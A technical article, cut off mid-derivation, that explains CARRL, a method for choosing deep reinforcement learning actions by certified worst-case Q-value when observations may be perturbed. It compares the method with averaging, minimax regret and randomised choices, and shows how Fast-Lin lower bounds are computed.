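# Choosing actions by certified worst-case value in deep reinforcement learning

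## Acting on observations that may be wrong

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward in its environment. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network holds what the agent has learned. Neural networks can react sharply to small changes in their input, so an agent that does well on accurate measurements may choose badly when a sensor is slightly off or someone tampers with its readings. One defence leaves the trained network unchanged and changes only how the agent picks its action. For each action, the agent computes a guaranteed lower bound on the action's value across every situation the measurement could represent, then takes the action with the highest bound. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2019) introduced the best-known method of this kind, CARRL,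 short for Certified Adversarially-Robust Reinforcement Learning.

### States, rewards and Q-values

Lütjens and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting a pedestrian. The *state* is the actual situation at a given moment, including the pedestrian's position and speed. The *actions* are 11 changes of heading, evenly spaced from −30 to 30 degrees, and the robot moves at a constant 1 m/s. The *reward* is 1 for reaching the goal, −0.25 for a collision, and 0 otherwise, including when time runs out.

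A reward that arrives later counts for less. Each time step multiplies it by a discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1. With $\gamma = 0.97$, for instance, a goal 20 steps away is worth $0.97^{20} \approx 0.54$ now. The *Q-value* of an action is the discounted future reward that the agent can expect after taking that action in a given state:

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t \;\middle|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a\right].$$

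Here $s$ is the state, $a$ the action, $r_t$ the reward at step $t$ and $T$ the last step; the expectation averages over the ways in which the environment may respond. The sum also depends on what the agent does after $a$. If it acts optimally from then on, the result is the optimal Q-value, $Q^*$. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, give the equation that $Q^*$ satisfies. Without their time index it reads

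$$Q^*(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\right],$$

so an action is worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, $s'$. An agent with access to $Q^*$ would not need to plan. It could compare 11 numbers and take the action with the largest.

Nobody can write down $Q^*$ for a robot among pedestrians, so a deep Q-network (DQN) approximates it. The network takes the state as input and outputs one Q-value for each action. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that value-based methods train the network to reduce the squared difference between its output and a target value. For a DQN, the target is the reward just received plus the discounted best Q-value that the network predicts for the next state. This is the right-hand side of the equation above, with an estimate in place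 of $Q^*$. We write $Q$, without a star, for the network's estimate, and call the difference between $Q$ and $Q^*$ the *value error*. Lütjens and colleagues assume that training removes this error, which is a strong assumption because the defence compares actions using only $Q$.

### How a small error changes the action

After training, the agent receives an *observation*, a reading of the true state that may be wrong. The undefended DQN rule, or *nominal policy*, treats this observation as the true state and takes the action with the highest Q-value.

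As an invented example, suppose that going straight has a Q-value of 0.15 and bearing right has one of 0.60 when the robot's input gives the pedestrian's true position. If the input places her 30 cm away from there, the Q-value of going straight might rise to 0.70 while that of bearing right barely changes. The nominal policy then goes straight and loses 0.45 in expected discounted reward. Nothing in its output looks wrong, because 0.70 is a plausible Q-value.

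A small change in the estimated values can change the chosen action. If the values of the best two actions differ by $g$, an error that lowers the higher value and raises the other by slightly more than $g/2$ each is enough to swap their order. Many swaps are harmless because neighbouring headings are only six degrees apart, and either is often good enough. A swap is dangerous when the action it ranks first is much worse in the true state. Lütjens and colleagues show such a run, in which the robot and a moving obstacle, each with a radius of 0.5 m, head for each other's starting positions. With random errors of up to 0.4 m in the obstacle's measured position, the plain DQN steers the robot into the obstacle.

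*Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (Zongo and Wei, 2026) studies small drones that use satellite positioning to stay apart. In cities, reflections from buildings can make a drone's measured position wrong by tens of metres, so a drone on a collision course may appear to be safely clear.

The robot's observations don't include the pedestrian's goal or how she will react to the robot. Because these parts of the state are missing, Lütjens and colleagues describe the task as partially observable. A common approach to such tasks is to maintain a belief, a probability distribution over possible states, and update it with each new reading. CARRL considers only the agent's current readings and how far off each may be, without keeping a belief or a memory of earlier readings.

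### Noise, attacks and the uncertainty set

An attacker who knows the network can search the observation errors available to him for one that makes a bad action look best. Such a deliberate, or *adversarial*, perturbation depends on what the robot is about to do, unlike ordinary sensor noise. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a library and benchmark for these attacks, credits Huang and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration. They altered observations with a simple gradient-based attack, which significantly reduced the performance of agents trained with DQN and two other standard algorithms. Lütjens and colleagues point out that an attacker could alter a robot's sensor readings if they travel over insecure messaging software, and that a failing or noisy sensor can produce a harmful error by accident.

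The distinction between noise and attacks matters because an agent that copes with random errors on average can still fail on an error computed to harm it. Random errors mostly fall well inside the range of possible errors, and few of them hit the most damaging combination. A guarantee that covers every error up to a given size holds against both noise and attacks, but the agent then also guards against errors that will hardly ever occur.

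To state such a guarantee one needs the *uncertainty set*, all the states that the agent treats as possible given its observation. Let $o_i$ be the reading of input $i$ and $\varepsilon_i$ the largest error that the agent allows for in it. In the simplest case the set is a box:

$$\mathcal{U}(o)=\{\,s:\ |s_i-o_i|\le\varepsilon_i\ \text{ for every input } i\,\}.$$

If the reading lies within $\varepsilon_i$ of the truth, then the truth lies within $\varepsilon_i$ of the reading, so the agent can work out from its measurement where the pedestrian might be. *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Everett, Lütjens and How, 2020), the extended journal version of the CARRL paper, defines the set for a family of norms, which give diamonds and ellipses as well as boxes.

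Each input has its own radius, which was one of the changes needed to adapt the method from image recognition. Pixels all share one scale, so a single radius is enough for an image, but a robot's inputs come in metres, radians and metres per second. A radius of 0.1 for all of them would mean 10 cm of position, nearly six degrees of angle and 0.1 m/s of speed, which is unlikely to match any real set of sensors. It would also treat as uncertain things that the robot knows exactly, such as its own goal. In the pedestrian experiments, only the two coordinates of the pedestrian's position have a radius above zero. Zongo and Wei allow for errors of up to 60 m in each position coordinate and 2 m/s in speed, and they treat headings as exact because these come from magnetic and inertial sensors. A zero radius assumes that the input is exact, which may be wrong. They note that an attacker who could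 also falsify headings could make a head-on encounter look like a crossing and so defeat their filter.

The designer chooses the *assumed radius*, the largest observation error the agent guards against. The *attack radius* is the size of the error actually applied, which the designer may not know. If the attack radius is larger than the assumed radius, the true state can fall outside the uncertainty set, and guarantees about the set then do not apply to that state.

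Gaussian noise adds a further difficulty because its errors have no upper limit. Everett and colleagues suggest assuming a radius of two standard deviations, which one can calculate from the sensor's datasheet, for 95% confidence. That confidence level applies to one reading of one quantity. With independent errors in both coordinates, the box contains the pedestrian's true position about 91% of the time, and the chance that it does so at every one of 50 independent steps is about 1%. Restoring 95% confidence over those 50 steps would require a radius of about 3.5 standard deviations.

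### Why certificates for classifiers are not enough

Research on image classifiers had already produced ways to prove that small changes to an image cannot alter its label. The robot could use such a method to check whether any state in the uncertainty set would change the nominal policy's preferred action. The result would be yes, no or undetermined. Everett and colleagues give three reasons why this check is not enough.

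A classifier's certificate assesses a decision without changing it. If the decision is sensitive to small changes in the image, a person can look at the image again. The robot has to act within a fraction of a second, and a warning alone is not enough to choose an action. It cannot stop, because the simulated robot always moves at 1 m/s and chooses only its heading.

An image has a correct label, and classifiers are usually scored as if all wrong labels were equally wrong. Actions have no such label, and taking a slightly longer route is a far smaller mistake than colliding with something. Everett and colleagues therefore use Q-values to rank actions across the uncertainty set, whereas a classifier's certificate gives only a yes-or-no result.

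Finally, they point out that errors in observation can change later states and total reward as well as the current action. *ARB4WM* (2026), another robustness benchmark, also stresses this. A wrong image label does not affect the next image, but a robot's current heading determines where it will be, and what it will measure, a second later. Q-values include future reward, so a method that ranks actions by them takes some account of these later effects. Everett and colleagues reasonably call this a first step, because the network learned its Q-values from accurate observations. The Q-values therefore predict future reward as if the robot will measure correctly from the next step on, which it will not do under a persistent attack.

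### Verifying, retraining or choosing differently

There are three ways to deal with a network that is sensitive to its input, and the literature does not always distinguish them.

One can *verify* a policy's network, which leaves the policy unchanged. Everett and colleagues call a network verified robust at an input if no perturbation within a known set can change its decision. Exact verifiers can always determine whether this is so, given enough time. Faster ones use *relaxation*, which replaces the network's nonlinear units with linear bounds. If they find a network robust at an input, the result is correct, but sometimes they produce no conclusive result.

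One can also train the network to be less sensitive, by adding perturbed observations to the training data or by penalising outputs that change too much between neighbouring inputs. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) introduces Advis, an algorithm of this type that uses trajectories from ordinary training to estimate how the policy would perform under attack, then trains on that estimate. Such training need not slow the agent down once it is running. But designers have to anticipate the errors that will occur, and success against known attacks is weak evidence of robustness to new ones. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites a 2023 finding by Korkmaz that even state-of-the-art robust agents remained vulnerable to perturbations along certain directions that do not depend on the policy.

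CARRL instead changes the choice of action while the agent runs. The network's weights stay fixed, and the designer can change the assumed radius at any time without retraining. But the agent has more to compute at every step, and any error in the network's value estimates directly affects the choice. A designer can also combine this method with robust training. Zongo and Wei, whose drones also correct for bad measurements at run time, expect the two approaches to complement each other but have not tested this.

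Lütjens and colleagues used "certification" for relaxed bounds on a network's output, which are faster to compute, and "verification" for exact ones. The journal version defines a certificate as information an algorithm can use to quantify the quality of its own solution. CARRL's certificate is an upper bound on how much worse the chosen action can be than the best one, as measured by the network's Q-values. It does not show that the robot will avoid a collision or that the chosen action would stay the same under a different perturbation.

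Recent surveys of the field have no obvious place for such a method. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) sorts methods by whether the guarantee is formal or probabilistic, whether it covers a single decision or a whole trajectory, and how strong it is. It places linear relaxation among the formal checks of single decisions. Its example is a navigation policy with an obstacle straight ahead, where the verifier has to show that "left" or "right" outscores "forward" for every input within the bounds of sensor noise. It covers run-time intervention separately, under shields and control-theory certificates that modify or reject unsafe actions. CARRL computes bounds as the formal checks do and intervenes at run time as shields and certificates do, but it has no separate definition of "unsafe" and ranks all actions by their lower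 bounds. The survey cites neither CARRL paper, but its subject is the checking of finished policies, so the omission is hardly a judgment on the method. Li and colleagues discuss CARRL in their review of certification, alongside methods that certify a policy after adding random noise to its observations.

### From image classifiers to CARRL

Computing exact output bounds for a network with the usual nonlinear units is NP-complete, which makes it too slow for a robot that must decide many times a second. In 2018 several groups published relaxations that gave up some precision for speed. One was Fast-Lin, by Weng and colleagues. Lütjens and colleagues describe it as 33 to 14,000 times faster than exact methods, with bounds within 10% of the true ones. Lütjens's group at MIT adapted code supplied by Weng to handle Q-values and a separate radius for each input.

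The result was presented at the Conference on Robot Learning in November 2019. The extended version was submitted to a journal in March 2020 and accepted in January 2021. It added the certificate on the chosen action, a variant of the method for agents that learn a policy directly, and tests on the video game Pong and against pedestrians who try to cause a collision.

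## Choosing the action with the best worst case

An agent that knows only that the true state lies somewhere in the uncertainty set can still compare its actions. The worst-case rule finds the lowest Q-value that each action has anywhere in the set, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest:

$$a_{\text{wc}}=\arg\max_{a}\ \min_{s\in\mathcal{U}(o)}Q(s,a).$$

The nominal policy, $\arg\max_a Q(o,a)$, uses only the reading at the centre of the set. If the assumed radius is zero, the set contains only that reading, so the two rules choose the same action.

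In the earlier invented example, going straight had a Q-value of 0.70 at the pedestrian's measured position and 0.15 at her true position 30 cm away, while bearing right stayed near 0.60. If the assumed radius is at least 30 cm, the set includes her true position, so the lowest value of going straight is at most 0.15. The robot then bears right without needing to know her true position, provided that the lowest value of bearing right over the set is higher than that of going straight.

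The rule takes the minimum separately for each action. Going straight may have its lowest value if the pedestrian stands a little to the left of the reading, while bearing right may have its lowest value if she stands a little to the right. She cannot be in both places, but the rule still judges each action by its own worst case. In return, the chosen action's Q-value is guaranteed to be at least its minimum wherever in the set the true state lies, and no other single action has a higher minimum.

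Lütjens and colleagues motivate the rule with an attacker who searches within the attack radius for an observation that makes the nominal policy take the action with the lowest Q-value in the true state. Everett and colleagues note that such an observation may not exist. This attacker assumes the agent follows the nominal policy. An attacker who knew about the defence would choose other observations, but the certified lower bound would still hold because it covers every state in the set.

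The set can also contain states far from the true one. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Sun and Zheng (2024), who apply the rule in training as well, point out that the worst state the agent considers can be two radii from the true state, because the reading may be off by one radius and the worst state may lie another radius further in the same direction. A robot that allows for 30 cm of error may therefore steer around a spot 60 cm from where a pedestrian actually is.

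### Worst case or average

An invented table shows what the rule gives up. Suppose the uncertainty set contains just two states.

| | Value in state 1 | Value in state 2 | Lowest value | Average at even odds | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Action B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

The worst-case rule picks B. It would still pick B if state 2 were 99% likely, because the uncertainty set contains no probabilities. An agent that does have a belief, a probability $b(s)$ for each state, can take the action with the highest average Q-value instead:

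$$a_{\text{avg}}=\arg\max_a\sum_s b(s)\,Q^*(s,a).$$

This rule, known as QMDP, comes from *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments* (Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling, 1995). In the table, it picks A whenever state 2 has a probability above 10%.

Choosing the action with the highest average value means accepting a small risk of disaster if the usual gain is large enough. Suppose that in the pedestrian task, with $\gamma=0.97$, going straight reaches the goal in 20 steps and a detour takes 22. The detour lowers the discounted reward by about 0.03. A collision on the first step would lower it by about 0.79, which is the lost goal reward plus the penalty of 0.25. Going straight therefore has the higher average value as long as the risk of a collision is below about 4%. Few people would want a robot to take that risk, but much of the problem is that the reward function penalizes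 collisions too lightly. If the penalty were 10 instead of 0.25, the threshold would fall to about 0.3%, although the designer would have to retrain the network.

QMDP is itself an approximation. Hauskrecht (2000), in *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, gives the exact rule. For each action, the rule adds the immediate reward, averaged over the belief, and the discounted value of the agent's belief after its next observation, averaged over what it may observe. QMDP replaces the second term with a value that assumes the agent will know the state exactly from the next step on.

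The difference matters when an action is useful mainly for the information it brings. Hauskrecht's example is a physician who can wait, order tests or operate. Suppose a test costs something and otherwise affects the patient exactly as waiting does. Its Q-value is then lower than that of waiting in every state, so QMDP never orders the test. The worst-case rule never orders it either, because it takes its minimum over the same kind of Q-values. Exact planning would account for the value of the test's information, but it is rarely practical beyond small cases. The problem is PSPACE-hard over a fixed number of steps. Hauskrecht reports that with no limit on the number of steps, the corresponding decision problem is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every instance.

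The choice between averaging and the worst case depends mostly on whether the agent has reliable probabilities. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that the standard model of partial observability cannot represent an attacker, because it assigns each state fixed probabilities of producing each observation. Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2024) reply in effect, in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL*, that the standard model applies once the attacker's strategy is fixed. They build beliefs about the true state that account for the attacker's aim, and they consider the worst-case approach overly conservative. However, the accuracy of these beliefs depends on their model of the attacker, while the worst-case rule requires only a limit on the size of the error the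 attacker can cause. Averaging is much easier to justify when the errors come from ordinary sensor noise with a known distribution.

### Minimax regret

The table's last column gives another criterion that works without probabilities. The *regret* of an action in a state is the amount by which it falls short of the best action there:

$$\rho(s,a)=\max_{a'}Q(s,a')-Q(s,a).$$

An agent that takes B gets 9 less than it could have in state 2, and one that takes A gets 1 less in state 1. The minimax regret criterion is to take the action whose largest regret is smallest, which here is A. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, defines the criterion for whole policies when the environment is unknown. The agent then chooses the policy whose worst shortfall over a class of possible environments is smallest.

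The ranking by regret can depend on an action that nobody would take. In this table, minimax regret picks A, as many people would, and the worst-case rule looks too cautious in picking B. If we add an action C, worth 12 in state 1 and −20 in state 2, the largest regret rises to 12 for A and 11 for B, and C's is 30. Minimax regret then picks B, although the values of A and B have not changed. The worst-case rule picks B with or without C. It also makes more sense where a low value means injury, since an agent that keeps regret small may still accept a very bad outcome if every alternative is nearly as bad in that state.

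Regret is also harder to bound. The worst-case rule needs one lower bound per action, or 11 for the robot. To bound regret tightly, the agent must compare actions within the same state, which for 11 actions means 110 ordered pairs. CARRL's certificate avoids these comparisons by subtracting the chosen action's lower bound from the highest value that any action might reach anywhere in the set. With exact bounds, the certificate is 10 − 1 = 9 for B and would be 10 − 0 = 10 for A. A's true maximum regret is only 1, but its certificate would be much larger because the 10 and the 0 are A's own values in two different states. Taking the action with the highest lower bound minimises the certificate but does not necessarily minimise regret.

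*Regret-based Defense in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2023) proposes regret as a defence against false observations, but defines it as the value of a policy without an attacker minus the value of the same policy with one. This measures how much value an attack can remove, rather than how far an action falls short of the best alternative. If the reading points to state 2, A can lose 10 and B can lose nothing, so minimising this kind of regret means choosing B, as the worst-case rule does.

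Even this quantity is hard to minimise, because there may be infinitely many attack strategies. The best policy for a whole run also need not contain the best policy for its later part, so values cannot be learned step by step in the usual way. Belaire and colleagues therefore train on an approximation, the sum over all steps of the reward at the observed state minus the lowest reward at any neighbouring state. They acknowledge that this approximation can also be conservative when nobody is attacking, and in one version they offset this by weighing the result against ordinary value.

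Their highway simulation shows why they care about the size of the loss. Without attacks, every agent scored about 22. Under attack, an agent trained to keep its actions constant changed its action only 5% of the time, but its score fell to 4.16. One regret-based agent changed its action 60% of the time and still scored 20.1. This is one set of examples with six to eight attempted attacks per agent, but it illustrates that an agent can change its action often and lose little of its score.

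### Randomising the choice

The rule always picks a single action, which can be a weakness. Suppose action A is worth 0 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, while action B is worth 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. Each has a worst case of 0. Choosing between them with a fair coin raises the worst-case expected value to 0.5, because the expected value is 0.5 in both states. This works only if the attacker fixes the observation before seeing the result of the toss, and it improves only the expected value, since each toss still yields 0 or 1.

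Randomising helps only when the actions have their bad outcomes in different states. In the earlier table, choosing A with probability $p$ gives an expected value of $1-p$ in state 1, so any chance of choosing A lowers the worst case below B's guaranteed 1.

Zhang and colleagues prove that such cases also arise over whole runs. In their three-state example, the attacker shows the agent a wrong state at every step, and the policy that would be optimal without the attack gets no reward. A policy that acts at random in every state is unaffected and still gets some. They use this example to show that, under attack, there may be no deterministic policy that matches every randomised one in all states, although there always is one without an attacker. They also prove that there may be no policy that is best in every state, so a designer may have to decide which states matter more.

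CARRL cannot use this because it computes a separate lower bound for each action, and those bounds don't show which states are bad for which action. If both bounds are 0, every mixture of the two actions also appears to be worth 0. To find the coin toss, the agent would have to bound the value of the mixture as a whole over the uncertainty set.

### Why not just enlarge the obstacle?

Robot designers can allow for an uncertain position more simply by treating the obstacle as larger than it is. The pedestrian's radius is one of the network's inputs, so the robot could input a larger radius and follow the nominal policy. Lütjens and colleagues say their rule differs from this because Q-values also reflect how the environment behaves, for instance whether the other agent is likely to make way.

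Everett and colleagues compared the two approaches for a pedestrian close to the robot and for one further away, and plotted the Q-values of going straight and turning fully right. Enlarging the pedestrian's radius to cover the whole region of uncertainty gave lower Q-values than the certified lower bounds for both actions at both distances, even though those bounds are already lower than the exact worst case.

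A plausible reason is that when the pedestrian's position is uncertain, the network still computes values as if she has her normal size and the robot will see her correctly from the next step on. An enlarged pedestrian stays large for the rest of the predicted run and blocks more of the way to the goal. Her radius also has to grow by 42 cm to cover the corners of a square with a half-width of 30 cm. But the comparison covers two positions and one network, and it concerns values, not decisions. If enlargement lowered the value of every action by the same amount, the robot's choices would not change. Enlargement also works only for obstacles, whereas the worst-case rule applies to any input, so it can also handle uncertainty about the robot's own speed.

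### Penalising actions whose value is uncertain

Everett and colleagues give a variant that prefers actions whose value changes little across the uncertainty set. Write $Q_L$ for an action's exact lowest value over the set and $Q_U$ for its highest. The reduced-sensitivity rule subtracts the spread between them, multiplied by a weight $\lambda\ge 0$:

$$a_{\text{RS}}=\arg\max_a\left[\,Q_L(o,a)-\lambda\bigl(Q_U(o,a)-Q_L(o,a)\bigr)\right].$$

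With $\lambda=0$ this is the worst-case rule. As $\lambda$ grows, the rule gives less weight to performance, and in the limit it selects the least sensitive action, however poorly that action performs. In practice the agent would use certified bounds for both terms. This makes the measured spread coarser, because part of it comes from the looseness of the bounds.

The penalty lowers an action's score for possible high values as well as low ones. Suppose one action is worth between 2 and 6 depending on the state, and another between 1.5 and 1.9. The first is better in every state, but with $\lambda=0.5$ it scores 0 and the second scores 1.3. This never happens with the worst-case rule, because an action that is better in every state also has the higher minimum. A designer might still want the variant if predictability mattered in itself, for example because people nearby have to anticipate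 what the robot will do.

A negative weight, which the paper does not consider, would make the agent less cautious. At $\lambda=-0.5$ the formula scores each action by the midpoint of its range, so the agent would pick A in the first table. Sun and Zheng similarly suggest that one could maximise the average or the best case over the set to get a different balance between robustness and efficiency.

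### Agents that learn a policy instead of Q-values

Some algorithms train a policy network that outputs a *logit* for each action, a score that the softmax function turns into a probability. Everett and colleagues adapt the rule to such agents when their actions are discrete, using a version of Soft Actor-Critic as the example. The agent computes a lower bound on each action's logit over the uncertainty set, in the same way as for Q-values, and takes the action with the highest bound. For a randomised policy, the agent can instead apply softmax to the lower bounds and sample an action. This does not reproduce the benefit of the coin toss above, because the probabilities depend only on the bounds, regardless of whether the actions fail in different states.

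The meaning of a worst-case logit is unclear. The paper treats logits as indicating how desirable an action is, but a logit is not a return, and its absolute size has no fixed meaning, because adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged.

Suppose the logits of actions A and B are 3 and 1 in one state, and 0 and 1 in another. The lowest logit is 0 for A and 1 for B, so the rule picks B. Now add 5 to both logits in the second state, making them 5 and 6. The action probabilities stay the same, but the lowest logits are now 3 for A and 1 for B, so the rule picks A. Training constrains the probabilities but not this offset, so the choice may depend on whatever offset training happens to produce. Q-values do not have this problem, because they measure discounted reward on the same scale in every state.

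Bounding the differences between logits would remove the dependence on the offset. These differences would still measure how strongly the policy prefers an action, not how much reward a wrong choice would lose. Soft Actor-Critic also trains networks that estimate Q-values, so a designer could apply the original rule to those estimates. Everett and colleagues report no experiments with the logit variant or the reduced-sensitivity rule.

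### Choosing the radius from a sensor model

All these rules need an uncertainty set, and the designer has to choose its size. If the sensor's error has a hard limit, the designer can use that limit as the assumed radius, and the set will always contain the true state. Gaussian errors have no such limit, so the designer has to accept some chance that the true state falls outside the set.

With the radius that Everett and colleagues suggest, two standard deviations (2σ), that chance depends on how many readings the guarantee has to cover. For $n$ coordinates over $T$ steps, with independent errors and a radius of $k$ standard deviations, the probability that every error stays within the radius is

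$$\bigl(2\Phi(k)-1\bigr)^{nT},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table gives this probability for $k=2$, and the radius that would restore 95%.

| What the set has to cover | Probability with a radius of 2σ | Radius needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate, one reading | 95% | 2.0σ |
| Two coordinates, one reading | 91% | 2.2σ |
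| One coordinate, 50 consecutive readings | 10% | 3.3σ |
| Two coordinates, 50 consecutive readings | 1% | 3.5σ |

The row to use depends on the claim the designer wants to make. With a radius of 2σ, a single coordinate falls outside its range in about 2.3 of 50 readings on average. Each miss voids the guarantee for only one decision, because the next reading produces a new set. The robot may still choose well, since a state just outside the set often has similar Q-values to those inside it. But if one bad decision can be fatal, the relevant probability is the one for the whole run.

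Moving from 2σ to 3.5σ triples the area of the box around the pedestrian, which makes the agent more cautious. For a single reading of two coordinates, a disc with 95% coverage is slightly smaller than a box with the same coverage. The disc's radius is 2.45σ, while the box's corners are nearly 3.2σ from its center. The largest plausible error is not always the best radius. In simulations with bounded random noise, the radius that earned the most reward was smaller than the noise limit.

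Independence is also a strong assumption. A satellite receiver near a tall building may give readings that are wrong in the same direction for many seconds. If the error stayed constant for a whole run, a radius of 2σ would cover one coordinate throughout in 95% of runs and at no point in the other 5%. That 95% is better than the table's 10%, but in the runs that miss, the robot can't recover through a correct reading a moment later. Real sensor errors fall somewhere between independent and constant, and where they fall can't be determined from a single standard deviation on a datasheet.

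In a deliberate attack, the attacker chooses the error, so the datasheet is no guide. The designer has to work out which false readings the agent could not recognise as false. Belaire and colleagues give the example of a speed limit sign. The agent has to allow for a changed number because it may pass unnoticed, but a speed limit sign altered to look like a stop sign may be easy to spot by other means.

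## Computing the lower bounds while the agent runs

At every step, the robot needs the lowest Q-value of each of its 11 actions over the uncertainty set, whatever radius the designer picks. CARRL instead uses lower bounds that take only a few matrix multiplications to compute. These bounds always hold, but they can be lower than the exact minima, by different amounts for different actions.

### Why the exact minimum is too slow

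The pedestrian network has two hidden layers of 64 units. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies $\text{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, so it is on when the sum is positive and off, with an output of zero, otherwise. As long as no unit switches between on and off, the Q-value is a linear function of the state, and its minimum is easy to find. But the 128 units allow up to $2^{128}$, or about $3\times10^{38}$, combinations of on and off.

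Exact solvers avoid checking most combinations of the units' on-off statuses. Some give each unit a binary variable for its status and solve a mixed-integer program. Reluplex, another solver, uses linear constraints and splits the problem in two when it has to settle a unit's status. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) report in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that Reluplex can still take a few hours to check one data point on a network with five inputs, five outputs and 300 hidden units.

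The exact problem is NP-complete. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always estimate the smallest harmful perturbation to within a factor of about $\ln n$, where $n$ is the number of units. Their proof covers perturbations measured by the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs. So any fast method of this kind must be loose on some networks.

The robot's problem is easier than these worst cases because only the pedestrian's two coordinates are uncertain. In a plane, 64 lines create at most 2,081 regions, so two layers of 64 units can divide the uncertainty set into at most $2{,}081^2$, or about 4.3 million, regions, though a small set would usually contain far fewer. An exact search might therefore be feasible for this network, but the time it takes would vary from step to step, and the number of regions could grow quickly with each additional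 uncertain input. When the possible states are few and discrete, as in CARRL's version of Pong, the agent can evaluate them all.

### The range of each unit

To derive the bound, write $x^{(0)}=s$ for the network's input. For a network with $m$ layers of weights,

$$z^{(k)}=W^{(k)}x^{(k-1)}+b^{(k)},\qquad x^{(k)}=\text{ReLU}\bigl(z^{(k)}\bigr),\qquad Q(s,a)=z^{(m)}_a .$$

Here $W^{(k)}$ and $b^{(k)}$ are the weights and biases of layer $k$, and the last layer has no ReLU. The robot's network has $m=3$ layers, two hidden and one output.

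The agent first needs a range for the input of every hidden unit, that is, numbers $l$ and $u$ such that $l\le z\le u$ for every state in the uncertainty set. In the first layer it can compute this range exactly. If the set is a box with radius $\varepsilon_i$ for input $i$, then

$$l^{(1)}=W^{(1)}o+b^{(1)}-|W^{(1)}|\,\varepsilon,\qquad u^{(1)}=W^{(1)}o+b^{(1)}+|W^{(1)}|\,\varepsilon,$$

where the bars mean the absolute value of each entry. Each range puts its unit in one of three classes:

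- An *active* unit has $l\ge 0$, so its output equals its input throughout the set.
- An *inactive* unit has $u\le 0$, so its output is always zero.
- An *undecided* unit has $l<0<u$, so it is on for some states and off for others.

Interval propagation is the way to continue that takes the least computation. It passes each unit's range, from $\max(0,l)$ to $\max(0,u)$, to the next layer, which combines the ends of these ranges in the same way as above, and repeats this until it reaches the output. *Neural Network Verification in Control* (Everett, 2021), a tutorial by one of CARRL's developers, places this method at the fast but conservative extreme. It is conservative because it lets every unit take its worst value independently, although all the units depend on the same state. If one unit is high only when the pedestrian is on the left and another only when she is on the right, interval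 propagation still allows for both being high, or both being low, at once.

### Two parallel lines

Fast-Lin, the method that CARRL adapts, keeps track of how each unit depends on the state. Active and inactive units are already linear over the set. For an undecided unit, Fast-Lin encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines:

$$d\,z\ \le\ \text{ReLU}(z)\ \le\ d\,(z-l),\qquad d=\frac{u}{u-l}.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over the range, $(l, 0)$ and $(u, u)$. No other straight line that stays above the ReLU is lower at any point in the range. The lower line has the same slope but passes through the origin.

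Suppose a unit's input lies between −0.5 and 1.5. The slope is then $1.5/2=0.75$, and the lines are $0.75z$ and $0.75z+0.375$. At $z=-0.5$ the lower line is at −0.375, although a ReLU can never output a negative number. In general its height there is $ul/(u-l)$. (The discussion by Everett and colleagues has $u+l$ in the denominator, but their definition of the line gives $u-l$.)

The error grows with the radius. For a range from $-w$ to $w$, the lines are $w/2$ apart, so doubling the range doubles the gap. In a deeper network, looser bounds on one layer also widen the ranges in the next, which can leave more units undecided there.

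### Working backwards from the Q-value

The Q-value of an action is a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer, plus a bias. To get a lower bound on the sum, Fast-Lin replaces each undecided unit with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative. Both lines have the same slope $d$, so the unit's weight is multiplied by $d$ in either case, and only the constant term differs. Active units have $d=1$ and inactive units have $d=0$.

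The result is linear in $z^{(m-1)}$, which is itself linear in the outputs of the layer before. The agent can repeat the replacement layer by layer until only the state remains. Let $D^{(k)}$ be the diagonal matrix of slopes in layer $k$, with $D^{(0)}$ the identity, and let $v^{(m)}$ be the row vector with a 1 for action $a$ and zeros elsewhere. The backward product is

$$v^{(k-1)}=v^{(k)}\,W^{(k)}\,D^{(k-1)},\qquad k=m,\dots,1,$$

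and for every state in the uncertainty set,

$$Q(s,a)\ \ge\ v^{(0)}s+c,\qquad c=b^{(m)}_a+\sum_{k=1}^{m-1}v^{(k)}\bigl(b^{(k)}-t^{(k)}\bigr).$$

The vector $t^{(k)}$ supplies the constant from the upper lines. Its entry for unit $r$ is $l_r^{(k)}$ if the unit is undecided and $v_r^{(k)}$ is negative, and 0 otherwise. Each unit with a nonzero entry lowers the bound by $|v_r^{(k)}|\,|l_r^{(k)}|$.

The agent computes the ranges for the second and later hidden layers in the same way, treating each hidden unit as an output and bounding it from below and above using the layers before it. The upper bound swaps the roles of the two lines, but because the lines are parallel, the slopes stay the same and one product $v^{(0)}$ works for both bounds.

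### The closed form

All that remains is to minimise a linear function over the uncertainty set. For a box, each input contributes separately. The worst state has $s_i=o_i-\varepsilon_i$ where $v^{(0)}_i$ is positive and $s_i=o_i+\varepsilon_i$ where it is negative. Writing $\underline{Q}(o,a)$ for the certified lower bound, we get

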